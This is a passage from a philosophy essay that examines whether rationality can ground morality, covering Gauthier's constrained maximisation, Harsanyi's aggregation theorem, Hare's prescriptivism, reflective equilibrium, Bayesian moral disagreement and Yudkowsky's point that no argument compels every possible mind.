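- Straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Both kinds of people can count on u′. The constrained maximiser adds what she gains by cooperating and subtracts what she loses to cheats, while the straightforward maximiser adds what he gains by cheating. Constraint therefore pays when

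rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′ > rq(1 − u′).

Moving the loss to the right-hand side and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

If u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3, and half the population is constrained, the first term on the right is 2 and the second is 1. To do better than straightforward maximisers, constrained maximisers must therefore be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a cheat. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers get about 0.43 on average and straightforward maximisers get 0.40. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, constrained maximisers get about 0.38 and straightforward maximisers get about 0.43.

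The result answers the Foole when the condition holds. It shows that he can be worse off for being the kind of person who cheats whenever it benefits him, and it doesn't assume that he cares about anyone else.

### When few people are trustworthy

With these payoffs, the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q. Even if almost everyone is constrained, p must be more than twice q.

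This is a problem for an argument meant to lead people out of a world without cooperation. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a person benefits from becoming constrained only when more than a third of the population already is. Below that level, becoming constrained makes her worse off. A society of cheats can therefore remain one even if all its members are rational and would prefer a society of cooperators.

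Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) improves the calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximiser trusts another who doesn't recognise her. Franssen still finds the argument defective, because it arguably applies only to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, Iris can't treat r as given, because she and the others have to predict one another's choices.

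Gauthier's rule is also hard to follow when many people cooperate, because they can't always withhold cooperation from the cheats alone. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who agree not to take steroids, one of whom suspects that a single competitor will cheat. Under Gauthier's rule, he should cooperate with the honest athletes and not with the cheat, but he can't take steroids against only one of the runners in a race. Similarly, a town can't easily stop a tax evader from using its roads. It could pay for a system that excludes cheats, but that would bring back much of the enforcement that Gauthier hoped to avoid.

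### Can a good disposition lead to irrational acts?

Now suppose that Paul's honey arrives before Iris has posted her coffee. He sent it because of her reputation as a constrained maximiser, and she will never deal with him again. The Foole would keep the coffee. Gauthier thinks that Iris should send it, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to have.

This principle has some unattractive consequences. A government may be safer if its enemies know that it would answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. If they attack anyway, retaliation may kill millions of people without saving anybody. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh, 1989) notes that Gauthier thought retaliation could be rational in such a case because forming the intention to retaliate was rational. Most people would probably say that the government had a good reason to form the intention but no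 longer has a good reason to carry it out.

MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's writings support two accounts of what happens when someone becomes constrained. On the first, Iris acquires a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her keep her agreements whatever she wants at the time. She may be wise to acquire it, because nobody would trust a disposition she could drop once the honey arrived. But Gauthier defines rational choice in terms of a person's present preferences, so Iris acts irrationally when the mechanism makes her keep an agreement against those preferences, even though she acquired it rationally.

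On the second account, which MacIntosh favours, Iris acquires a new preference. She comes to want, for its own sake, to keep her word to people who share this preference, and she wants this more than she wants to keep the coffee. Sending the coffee is then voluntary and rational, but she is no longer constraining her pursuit of what she wants, because sending it is what she most wants to do.

A Humean could accept this second account. It shows that a person's existing ends may give her a reason to acquire a new final end, much as a lonely man may have a reason to take up dancing and come to love it. But the Foole hasn't acquired the new preference. If he receives Paul's honey, Gauthier can tell him at most that he would have done better to acquire that preference beforehand.

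McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, discusses an alternative in which a resolute person carries out a plan because she has adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. Iris would then need neither hypnosis nor a new preference to follow through. Resolute people will often do better than others, but the Foole will still ask why he should follow yesterday's plan when something else would serve him better today.

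Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 and later took up McClennen's idea. He also came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from an assurance game, in which each person does best if everyone cooperates and the only difficulty is whether they can trust one another. Iris's new preference would put her in such a game, because she would then value a fair exchange more than a successful fraud. The Foole still values fraud more, so he isn't in one.

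### People with nothing to offer

The condition also implies that constraint is harder to justify as the gains from cooperation shrink. If u″ falls from 2/3 to 0.4 and the other figures stay the same, p must be more than fifteen times q. If a person would gain nothing by cooperating with some group, u″ equals u′, and no amount of translucency would make it worth her while to deal honestly with them.

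Some people with severe disabilities would fall into this group for anyone who doesn't already care about them. So would people not yet born, who can't return a favour to anyone alive today. Ana's dog can't make agreements, so Ben breaks none by beating it. A contractarian can point out that such people often have friends and relatives who have something to offer and will insist on protecting them. This helps those with powerful friends, but it makes the others' protection depend on how much somebody else loves them.

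The drowning stranger is in a better position. He might rescue Ben one day, so Ben might accept a rule that strangers rescue each other when it is easy. But if Ben knows that the stranger is a poor swimmer who will never return to the river, he has little to gain from including him in the agreement. Gauthier can reply that the rule covers strangers in general, and that others will notice when people make exceptions. Whether they notice is an empirical question about translucency, and only Ana is there to see what Ben does.

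People who have something to offer still have to agree on terms. Gauthier measures each bargainer's concession as a share of the most she could have gained from cooperating, and recommends terms that make the largest concession as small as possible. Suppose Ingrid and Jonas could run a business so that she gains £900 and he gains nothing, so that he gains £300 and she gains nothing, or in any proportionate mixture of the two. If utility is proportional to money, each should concede half, so Ingrid gains £450 and Jonas £150.

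These gains depend on where the bargainers start. If Ingrid had first robbed Jonas of everything he owned, she would enter the bargain rich and he would accept very little. Gauthier excludes such starting points with a rule he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke's theory of property. Uzan-Milofsky explains that it prohibits a person from worsening anyone else's situation except to avoid worsening her own. The usual test is whether the other person would have been better off in her absence. Ben could pass this test, since the stranger would also be drowning if Ben had stayed at home.

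Gauthier's argument relies on a moral premise most clearly in its proviso. Plausibly, nobody should profit from earlier robbery. But if Jonas is starving, he may do better to accept Ingrid's terms than to hold out, and she may do better to offer them than to return what she took. Gauthier thinks that people won't willingly keep an agreement that grew out of force. This is often true, but someone in a strong enough position can tolerate some resentment.

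Uzan-Milofsky finds a moral premise even earlier in the argument. Gauthier's "fully rational" agents pursue mutual advantage even when it conflicts with their own, and Gauthier defines morality as an impartial constraint on the pursuit of self-interest. So in her view he builds impartiality into his definition of full rationality. This criticism seems too strong when applied to the condition on p and q, which assumes no concern for others. But it is fair when applied to the claim that Iris should send the coffee after the honey has arrived, because at that point her only reason to send it is a commitment to mutual advantage.

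### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi found a way to give weight to everyone's preferences, including those of people with nothing to offer. Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick assumed that we should add up people's well-being. Harsanyi argued for this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

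Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population. It concerns each individual's ranking of lotteries and an overall ranking, which Harsanyi took to be society's preferences. It has three conditions:

1. Each individual's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility, such as transitivity and independence.
2. The social ranking satisfies them too.
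3. The social ranking respects unanimity. If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, society ranks it at least as high, and if someone also strictly prefers it, society ranks it strictly higher.

Social utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with a positive weight for each person. This is surprising because none of the conditions is stated in terms of addition.

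A case with two people shows where the adding comes from. Kofi and Lena's town will build one of four things, and each of them gives the options these utilities:

| | Kofi | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 1 | 0 |
| Swimming pool | 0 | 1 |
| Theatre | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 |

Consider a lottery with a 0.6 chance of the library, a 0.3 chance of the pool and a 0.1 chance of the car park. Kofi's expected utility from it is 0.6 and Lena's is 0.3, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the theatre. By the third condition, society must be indifferent too.

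Let the social utility of the car park be 0, that of the library a, and that of the pool b. Since the social ranking satisfies the axioms, the social utility of the lottery is its expected value, 0.6a + 0.3b. The theatre must have the same social utility, which equals Kofi's utility from the theatre multiplied by a, plus Lena's multiplied by b. The weights a and b are both positive, because the library is better than the car park for Kofi and no worse for Lena, and the pool is better for Lena and no worse for Kofi.

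The theorem doesn't determine the size of the weights. If a and b are both 1, the library and the pool tie at 1 and the theatre comes third with 0.9. If a stays at 1 and b is 2, the pool comes first with 2, followed by the theatre with 1.2 and the library with 1. The town can't settle the matter by saying that everyone counts equally, because the choice of 0 and 1 on each person's scale is arbitrary. Somebody still has to judge whether Kofi gains as much from the library as Lena gains from the pool.

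### Sen's objection: utility and well-being

Greaves attributes to Amartya Sen and John Weymark the objection that the theorem adds up numbers representing preferences among gambles, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being.

Suppose that a patient's well-being would be 0 in poor health, 50 in fair health and 100 in excellent health, on some independent scale. She hates risking her health, so she would exchange fair health for a gamble between poor and excellent health only if the chance of excellent health were at least 0.8. Her utility for fair health is therefore 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, although her well-being would be only halfway up its scale. If social utility is a sum of utilities like this, it may not be a sum of well-being, and Harsanyi hasn't shown that utilitarianism is true.

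Harsanyi replied that people's choices among risks show how much the outcomes matter to them. On his view, the patient insists on a 0.8 chance because losing fair health matters more to her than gaining excellent health. He may well be right about her, but some people dislike gambling itself, and their choices would show something other than how much the outcomes matter to them.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, by questioning whether there was ever an independent scale on which fair health scores exactly 50. She tentatively concludes that when earlier utilitarians talked about well-being, they could say that one life went better than another, but the word didn't determine precisely how much better. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale that decision theory provides, and Greaves calls Sen and Weymark's objection "a semantic storm in a teacup". If she is wrong, the theorem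 still restricts the form of the social ranking, but it gives utilitarians less than Harsanyi claimed.

### Diamond's objection: fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to applying the axioms to society at all. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine that Kofi and Lena need equally. Each has a utility of 1 with the dose and 0 without it, and their utilities count equally.

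| | Kofi's expected utility | Lena's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Kofi | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it to Lena | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The social ranking treats giving the dose to Kofi, giving it to Lena, and tossing a coin as equally good. If society is indifferent between the first two options, the axioms require it to be indifferent between them and any lottery over them. But Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives Lena a fair chance that she wouldn't have if the doctor just gave the dose to Kofi.

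Harsanyi replied that someone who chooses for other people should meet standards of rationality at least as high as in her own affairs. If independence is a good rule when the doctor spends her own money, she should also follow it when she treats patients. This reply is convincing only if Diamond's preference is irrational. Diamond can say that the doctor has a moral reason to toss the coin that doesn't arise in private choices, since she can't treat herself unfairly by buying one thing instead of another.

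*Social welfare functions and fairness* (Karni, 1996) shows that a theorem like Harsanyi's can avoid the objection by including the fairness of the procedure in the description of a social state. Receiving the medicine after a fair toss is then a different outcome from receiving it through favouritism. The same method rescued Maurice's preferences about holidays, and it needs the same kind of restriction here. The doctor may distinguish two outcomes by how fairly she reached them, but presumably not by whether she tossed the coin with her left hand. In Karni's version, the ranking reflects the views about procedural fairness that members of the society already hold, so the axioms don't have to supply them.

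### Why should Ben follow the social ranking?

Even if all three conditions are sound, they apply only to a ranking made on behalf of everyone. Ben has his own ranking, which satisfies the axioms and gives the stranger's preferences a negative weight. Harsanyi can prove that this ranking doesn't respect unanimity, since Ben's preference for the drowning would prevail even if he were the only person who wanted it. But Ben never claimed to be ranking outcomes on everyone's behalf. The moral premise is that there is such a ranking, that each person's preferences count positively in it, and that Ben ought to be guided by it.

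Harsanyi's other argument makes the premise about impartiality explicit. He asks what an observer would choose if she had an equal chance of being any member of society. She would maximise average expected utility, provided she accepts the usual axioms and can compare different people's gains. Greaves explains that Harsanyi identifies the moral point of view with an impartial one that gives equal positive weight to each person's interests. Rawls used a similar device but thought people who didn't know their place in society would choose to make the worst-off position as good as possible, so even impartial agents may disagree.

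An observer with an equal chance of being Ben or the stranger would probably want the rope thrown, because a life matters more than the pleasure of seeing someone drown. But Ben knows which of them he is, so he needs a reason to choose as if he didn't. Harsanyi, like Gauthier, asks a person to be guided by a choice he would have made in a position he isn't in.

The sum also gives weight to Ben's malice. If we scale his utility and the stranger's from 0 to 1 and weight them equally, throwing the rope gives the stranger 0.8 and Ben 0.2, while walking away gives the stranger 0.1 and Ben 0.9, so each option scores 1. Almost nobody would accept that scaling, but on any scaling, enough spectators who shared Ben's wish could outweigh the stranger's life. Harsanyi later proposed to leave malicious preferences out of the sum, because people don't owe each other help in hurting someone else. That is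 a reasonable moral judgement, but it doesn't follow from the axioms, which treat a preference for a drowning like any other.

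## Rationality as a limit on how moral beliefs are formed

Harsanyi kept malicious preferences out of his sum by making a moral judgement that his axioms didn't supply. A more modest view applies rational standards only to how people form and revise their moral beliefs, and doesn't expect rationality to supply the judgements themselves. On this view, Ana could be irrational about cruelty and Ben rational if she had picked up her opinion from a slogan and he had thought his through.

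The view plausibly makes four demands:

- *Consistency.* Nobody should believe both that killing is always wrong and that the state may execute murderers.
- *Like judgements of like cases.* If a landlord thinks his tenant ought to pay for a broken window, he should think that he ought to pay if he were ever a tenant in the same circumstances.
- *Correct non-moral facts.* If an angler leaves fish to suffocate because he thinks they feel nothing, he should reconsider when he learns that they do.
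- *Revision under criticism.* A woman who discovers that her opinion rests on a bad argument should find a better argument or hold the opinion less firmly.

As in the petrol cases, factual beliefs strictly need only fit the evidence.

These demands can settle many disputes that look moral. Robinson, in *Reflections on Moral Disagreement, Relativism, and Skepticism About Rules*, describes people who disagree about how to dispose of an estate because they disagree about what a lost will said. Finding the will might end their quarrel, so he doesn't think it is properly a moral one. He reserves "radical moral disagreement" for disputes that remain once both sides accept all the relevant non-moral facts, and in which neither can fault the other without begging the question.

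Ana and Ben seem to have a disagreement of this kind, because Ben can meet all four demands. He knows the facts, and he thinks that anyone may leave a stranger to drown, even if he is the stranger. He listens to Ana's criticisms and finds that each depends on something he doesn't accept.

### Hare's argument from the word "ought"

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, in *How to Decide Moral Questions Rationally*, claims that rationality requires much more than this. He blames a common mistake, the belief that reason can only discover facts. Philosophers who make this mistake either go looking for moral facts or conclude, like the emotivists, that moral thinking isn't rational. Hare thinks that moral judgements are prescriptions, more like instructions than reports, and that prescriptions have a logic of their own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

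1. Someone who sincerely says that a person ought to do something is prescribing it.
2. The word "ought" makes the prescription universal, so it covers every case with the same general features, whoever is in it.
3. Those cases include ones in which the speaker is on the receiving end, with the preferences of the person who is there now.
4. If she fully understands those preferences, she will want them satisfied, as strongly as that person does, in the case where she is in his place.
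5. So she must give equal weight to equal preferences, and prescribe whatever satisfies everyone's preferences best in total.

The conclusion is a form of utilitarianism that counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an example from Hare's 1963 book *Freedom and Reason*. Suppose Rosa owes money to Sam, Sam owes money to Tess, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. Sam can decide to have Rosa imprisoned without committing himself to anything else. But if he says he *ought* to, he implies that Tess ought to imprison him, and he is unlikely to prescribe that. Hare thinks the argument works even if Sam has no debts, because Sam must still prescribe his own imprisonment for the imaginary case in which he is in Rosa's position.

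This is enough to expose an ordinary hypocrite. To reach utilitarianism, Hare also needs the fourth step, which he defends in *Moral Thinking* (1981). In *Fanático moral*, Oliveira (2021) calls it the principle of conditional reflection, the principle that I can't know how badly someone is suffering unless I acquire an equally strong wish about what should happen to me if I were in their place. Once Sam acquires Rosa's wish to stay free, he can weigh it against his wish for his money, as he would two conflicting wishes of his own.

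Hare illustrates the weighing with a driver who can't park without moving somebody's bicycle. Suppose his desire to park has a strength of 8 and the owner's desire that he leave the bicycle alone has a strength of 5. If he imagines being the owner, he acquires a wish of strength 5 that the bicycle be left alone if he were in the owner's place. His desire to park is stronger, so he ought to move the bicycle. The same reasoning would give the same answer if he owned the bicycle and somebody else wanted to park.

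### The fanatic

The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* applies the argument to a captain named Bligh, who thinks he ought to have Burkitt flogged. Bligh must be willing to prescribe his own flogging if he were in Burkitt's position. Only a fanatic could do this, by which Hare means someone who would rather see the disobedient flogged than escape a flogging himself.

Hare's chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963) concerns people who trample on others' interests in pursuit of an ideal, and his main example is a Nazi. Hare imagines showing the Nazi proof that he and his family are Jewish. If the Nazi is consistent, he must agree that they should all be sent to the camps. Most Nazis would presumably have looked for an exception. But *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) asks what Hare can say about a Nazi who sincerely prescribes his own extermination,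 and whether Hare has to admit that this Nazi makes no error.

In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare more or less admits that he has no logical argument against some fanatics. Oliveira explains that Hare separates impure fanatics, who reason badly, have the facts wrong or fail to imagine their victims' position, from pure fanatics, who make none of these mistakes. Better information and clearer thinking would probably change the minds of impure fanatics. Hare has no such argument against pure fanatics, but he thinks they are very rare and do most of their harm by deceiving other people, who could learn to see through them.

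By 1981, Hare thought he had a better answer, which treated an ideal as one more preference, weighted by how strongly people hold it and how many do. If the Nazi admits that his side's wish for the extermination is weaker than the victims' wish to live, he must give it up. If he claims that it is stronger, Hare's utilitarianism implies that he should go ahead. Hare thinks it very unlikely that any real group of fanatics has a wish that strong.

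Hare is surely right about the likelihood, but few people think that the persecution is wrong only because the persecutors don't want it enough. Harsanyi refused to count malicious wishes, but Hare can't easily do the same if his theory is to follow from the meaning of "ought", because the logic of the word doesn't distinguish decent preferences from vicious ones.

The 1981 reply also works only if the fanatic has to weigh everyone's preferences equally. Gale argues in *Hare's Error* that Hare's premises don't require this. Hare says that moral judgements are universal only in the sense that they entail identical judgements about cases with identical general features. A person can satisfy that condition while giving some people's interests more weight than others', as long as she does the same in every similar case. For example, the driver might hold that nobody may move another person's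 bicycle without permission, however badly he needs to park. This rule applies to him whether he owns the bicycle or the car, and it requires him, as the driver, to leave the bicycle where it is.

Hare could reply that if the driver has fully imagined both positions, he already has both wishes, and the stronger one should win. But people don't always let their strongest wish win, even when nobody else is involved. A recovering gambler may want to bet more than he wants anything else that evening, and still act on a rule against betting. If he can do that without a logical mistake, the driver can acquire the owner's wish, weigh it against his own, and then follow his rule about property. The Stanford entry on Hare raises a related doubt with the example of imagining that one is Napoleon. Identifying completely with Napoleon seems to involve prescribing his victory, but Hare needs the person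 to give Napoleon's wishes only as much weight as everybody else's. The entry questions whether the logic of "ought" and "I" can prove that people must identify with others to exactly this degree.

So the pure fanatic can be logical, and someone can accept Hare's account of "ought" without being a utilitarian. The argument applies to Ben only if he makes moral judgements. Hare accepts that anyone can avoid its constraints by making none, and Ben can leave the rope on the bank without claiming that he ought to.

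### Reflective equilibrium

Hare thinks people should rely on their moral intuitions in everyday life, because they seldom have the time or the impartiality to work out the best outcome. But he doesn't think intuitions can justify a moral theory, and he points out that John Rawls and Robert Nozick consulted theirs and reached radically opposed conclusions. Most moral philosophers are more willing to start from intuitions, as long as those intuitions are open to revision.

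Rawls called his version of this method reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person begins with her considered judgements, those she makes when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, she can revise either. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she makes only small corrections to her initial judgements. In wide reflective equilibrium, the version most philosophers defend, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Nobody could consider all of these, so the method describes an ideal people can only approach.

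Suppose a woman promised her dying father she would scatter his ashes on a distant lake. Nobody else knows about the promise, and the journey would cost money she could put to better use. Petra and Omar both feel at first that she should go. Petra is also attracted to the principle that promises matter only because of their effects, such as the trust they create. After long reflection, she keeps the principle and decides that her feeling comes from a useful habit that is mistaken in this case. Omar rejects the principle and still judges that the woman should go. Each has heard the other's arguments and adjusted their other beliefs to fit. Both have reached wide reflective equilibrium, yet they disagree about whether the woman has a reason to go.

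T. M. Scanlon doesn't think such cases make moral justification relative to the person. He says Omar can find where he and Petra diverged and ask which of them made the better decision there. Even if Omar accepts that she followed the method conscientiously, he needn't conclude that her principles are justified, or that she is justified in accepting them. If he finds both sets of decisions equally good, he can say that both views are equally justified, which is as objective a judgement as saying that one is better.

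This is a fair answer to the charge of relativism, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped the method would lead rational people to the same conclusions. Omar can only use his own considered judgements to decide whose decision was better, and Petra, using hers, may reach the opposite verdict.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath gave a more extreme example in 2010. Someone might begin with the considered judgement that morality requires killing people at random, and the standard account of the method doesn't exclude this. A philosopher could require people to start only from judgements that are already justified. Defenders of the method mostly reject this requirement, because deciding in advance which judgements are justified would mean taking sides on questions the reflection was meant to answer. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues against preselecting considered judgements. The Stanford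 entry compares such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings. The comparison is apt, but other scientists can show the creationist fossils and rock layers that his theory didn't lead him to expect, and it is harder to think of anything comparable to show someone who believes morality requires random killing.

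### Coins and promises

A calculation makes this difference between moral and empirical disagreement more precise. Suppose Petra and Omar know that a bent coin lands heads either 70 or 30 per cent of the time. Petra's prior odds that it favours heads are 1:9 (a probability of 10 per cent), and Omar's are 9:1 (90 per cent). They toss it 20 times and get 14 heads.

Each head is 7/3 times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, and each tail is 3/7 times as likely. The 6 tails cancel 6 of the heads, so the whole sequence is (7/3)⁸, or about 879, times as likely if the coin favours heads. Petra and Omar each update by multiplying their prior odds by this likelihood ratio. Petra's odds rise to about 98:1 and Omar's to about 7,900:1.

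Now suppose they have the same prior odds on whether promises bind people apart from their effects. They watch people keep and break promises, and they see friendships end, businesses fail and some liars confess out of guilt. These things would be just as likely to happen if promises mattered only for their effects, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

| | Coin favours heads: before | Coin favours heads: after | Promises bind apart from effects: before | Promises bind apart from effects: after |
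|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 10% | 99.0% | 10% | 10% |
| Omar | 90% | 99.99% | 90% | 90% |

More tosses would overcome a much larger disagreement about the coin. Even if Petra had begun at one in a million, 42 heads in 60 tosses would have taken her above 99 per cent. But a thousand more observations of promises would leave her at 10 per cent. Neither of them ever holds probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit with a Dutch book.

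The example assumes that no observation favours either moral view, which some philosophers would reject. If moral facts were natural facts that had effects, people might detect them as they detect the bend in a coin. Hare would object to assigning probabilities at all, since he doesn't think moral judgements are primarily statements of fact. And many real disagreements about promises are partly empirical. If Omar's confidence depended on believing that people who break one promise in secret soon break others, a study of their behaviour could lower it.

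The calculation also leaves out argument. Someone who gives a proven theorem a probability of 10 per cent is making a mistake, which a proof could correct without any observation. An argument might correct Petra or Omar in the same way, but it would have to start from premises that they both accept or that nobody can rationally reject. Kant and Gewirth looked for such an argument, but Ben seems able to reject a premise of their arguments.

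### Can intuitions serve as evidence?

Omar may say that they have left out some of their evidence, namely the feeling they share that the woman ought to scatter the ashes. An experience is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. If people have some ability to recognise moral truths, they are more likely to feel bound by a promise to the dead when they really are bound.

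Suppose each such intuition is three times as likely if promises bind independently of their effects as if they don't. A single intuition would raise Petra's confidence from 10 to 25 per cent. Four independent ones would multiply her odds by 81 and raise her confidence to 90 per cent, where Omar began. If intuitions are evidence of this strength, people could resolve moral disagreements in much the same way as disagreements about coins.

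Petra will dispute the figure of three. She thinks any society that relies on promises will teach its children to feel guilty about breaking them, whether or not promises have any further importance. If she is right, the feeling is equally likely either way and the ratio is still 1. She can also deny that the four intuitions are independent, since four people with the same upbringing may provide no more evidence than one person questioned four times.

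In 1979 Richard Brandt made the general objection that nobody had given a reason to think that believing a moral claim strongly at the outset makes it more credible. A person who starts from false intuitions and makes them fit together might end up with a coherent fiction. The objection doesn't apply to eyesight, because people can check it. If someone insists that a green object is red, everybody else's testimony gives him good reason to think that his eyes are at fault or that he has misunderstood the word. Hare points out that a vegetarian surrounded by meat-eaters needn't draw a similar conclusion, because he understands "wrong" perfectly well and being outnumbered doesn't show that his moral faculty is defective.

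Psychologists and philosophers have found some ways to test intuitions without first deciding which are true. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that professional philosophers' answers to moral problems changed with the order and wording of the problems, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Since the order of the questions doesn't affect the right answer, this shows that such intuitions are less reliable than people assume. But they may still be right more often than not, so the result doesn't show that they provide no evidence, which would mean a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

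Peter Singer argues that some intuitions deserve no weight. Most people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills a different man. Singer explains the difference by evolution: our ancestors could kill by pushing for millions of years, but killing by throwing a switch became possible only recently. He then argues that how long a method of killing has existed doesn't matter morally. That is very plausible, but it is a moral judgement, and he needs it to reject the intuition. A defender of reflective equilibrium can accept Singer's argument and revise her judgements about the footbridge, using the method he attacks.

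Doing without intuitions completely would be hard, because someone who gave no weight to any of them would lose the judgement that agony is bad along with the one about promises. So Petra and Omar can both use intuitions as evidence, but to agree on how much a particular intuition counts, they would need to agree on where it came from and whether that source tends to produce true moral beliefs. They can study the intuition's origin together, but they can test whether the source produces true moral beliefs only by comparing its results with other moral beliefs.

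### Aumann's theorem and the missing common prior

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same prior and update correctly can't "agree to disagree". If each knows both of their current probabilities for a claim, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

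Suppose that Petra and Omar now start with the same prior probability, 50 per cent, that the coin favours heads. Petra secretly sees one toss land heads and moves to 70 per cent. Omar secretly sees another land tails and moves to 30 per cent. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw. One head and one tail cancel out, so they both return to 50 per cent.

Honest and rational people can go on disagreeing about morality after comparing opinions if they lack the common prior that the theorem assumes. In the coin example, Petra can move towards Omar only because she knows where he started, and can therefore infer from his announcement that he has seen something she hasn't. When he announces that he is 90 per cent confident about promises, she learns only that he started there, because he has no hidden observation for her to infer. They can know each other's probabilities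 perfectly, update without error and remain at 10 and 90 per cent.

Petra could treat Omar's prior as a kind of testimony if she thought that people's initial moral opinions tend to be right. She may not think that, and even if she does, she has an initial opinion too and would need a reason to trust his more than hers. Without one, she could justify at most moving to a view between his and her own.

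### Does the evidence permit only one answer?

Aumann's theorem would apply to Petra and Omar if rationality required them to have the same prior. Harsanyi held something close to this, that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Philosophers defend a similar claim called *uniqueness*, which says that a body of evidence permits at most one rational attitude to any proposition. *Permissivists* deny this and think people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally disagree. Broome took the permissivist view of his optimistic farmers.

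Roger White argued for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose the evidence permitted Petra either to believe or to disbelieve that the woman must keep her promise. Then it seems she could just as well take a pill that would give her one of the two beliefs at random. That is a poor way to find out the truth, so White doubts that the evidence could permit both beliefs.

A permissivist can reply that, by Petra's standards for weighing evidence, her present belief is probably true, while the pill would give her a false one about half the time. So she has a reason to refuse the pill even if Omar's standards are as reasonable as hers. This explains why she doesn't regard her belief as arbitrary. It is less clear why she should keep trusting her standards once she admits that she could just as reasonably have had others that would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

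The dispute hardly matters for the coin, because after 20 tosses Petra and Omar are both at least 99 per cent confident, whether or not one of them began with an irrational prior. It matters a great deal for their opinions about promises, which don't change at all. If uniqueness holds for moral questions, at most one of them can be rational, and all rational people with the same evidence would hold the same moral opinions with the same confidence. Many rationalists hoped for this agreement, although people who reached it might still not be moved to act on their shared opinions.

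Uniqueness also doesn't specify which opinion is rational. Petra and Omar could ignore their hunches and divide their confidence equally, but the result would depend on how the possibilities are listed. If the possibilities are that promises bind apart from their effects and that they don't, each gets a probability of one half. Omar could instead list three: that promises never bind in this way, that they bind only while the other person is alive, and that they bind even after the other person's death. Dividing equally then gives a probability of two thirds to the claim that at least some promises bind apart from their effects. The axioms of probability don't favour either list.

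Permissivists don't have to accept every prior. Most would reject one on which each head makes tails more likely on the next toss, even though that prior may be coherent. But to call it irrational, they need a standard beyond coherence, and Ana can ask whether the same standard would rule out the prior of a man who starts out nearly certain that a stranger's death doesn't matter.

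## Which minds count as rational

A philosopher who calls a coherent prior irrational needs a way to decide which minds count as rational. If she counts only minds that care whether a stranger drowns, every rational mind will care, but only because of her definition. If she counts every possible mind, there may be nothing they all accept. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, holds that for any argument, however good it seems to us, some possible mind would reject it.

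### The grey man, the tortoise and the urn

Yudkowsky begins by pointing out that a claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer has two to the trillionth chances to be false. The number of chances proves little by itself, because the claim that no even number above 2 is prime has infinitely many chances to be false and is still true.

Yudkowsky's better argument is that minds are physical systems. Suppose that when a mind accepts an argument, one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts. If the argument convinced every possible mind, something nobody built into the system would have to stop him. So whether an argument convinces a mind depends on how the mind works as well as on the argument. Yudkowsky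 is attacking the idea that every mind contains a reasonable core that would overrule the rest if given a good enough argument.

One might object that the grey man only breaks a signal. If the system still planned and spoke as though it accepted the conclusion, we would say that it agreed and had a faulty transistor. But the engineer could also change how the system uses the conclusion. The argument then works as long as the altered system is still a mind, and there must be some limit to how much can be altered before it stops being one. Yudkowsky says that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock rather than a perfectly open-minded philosopher.

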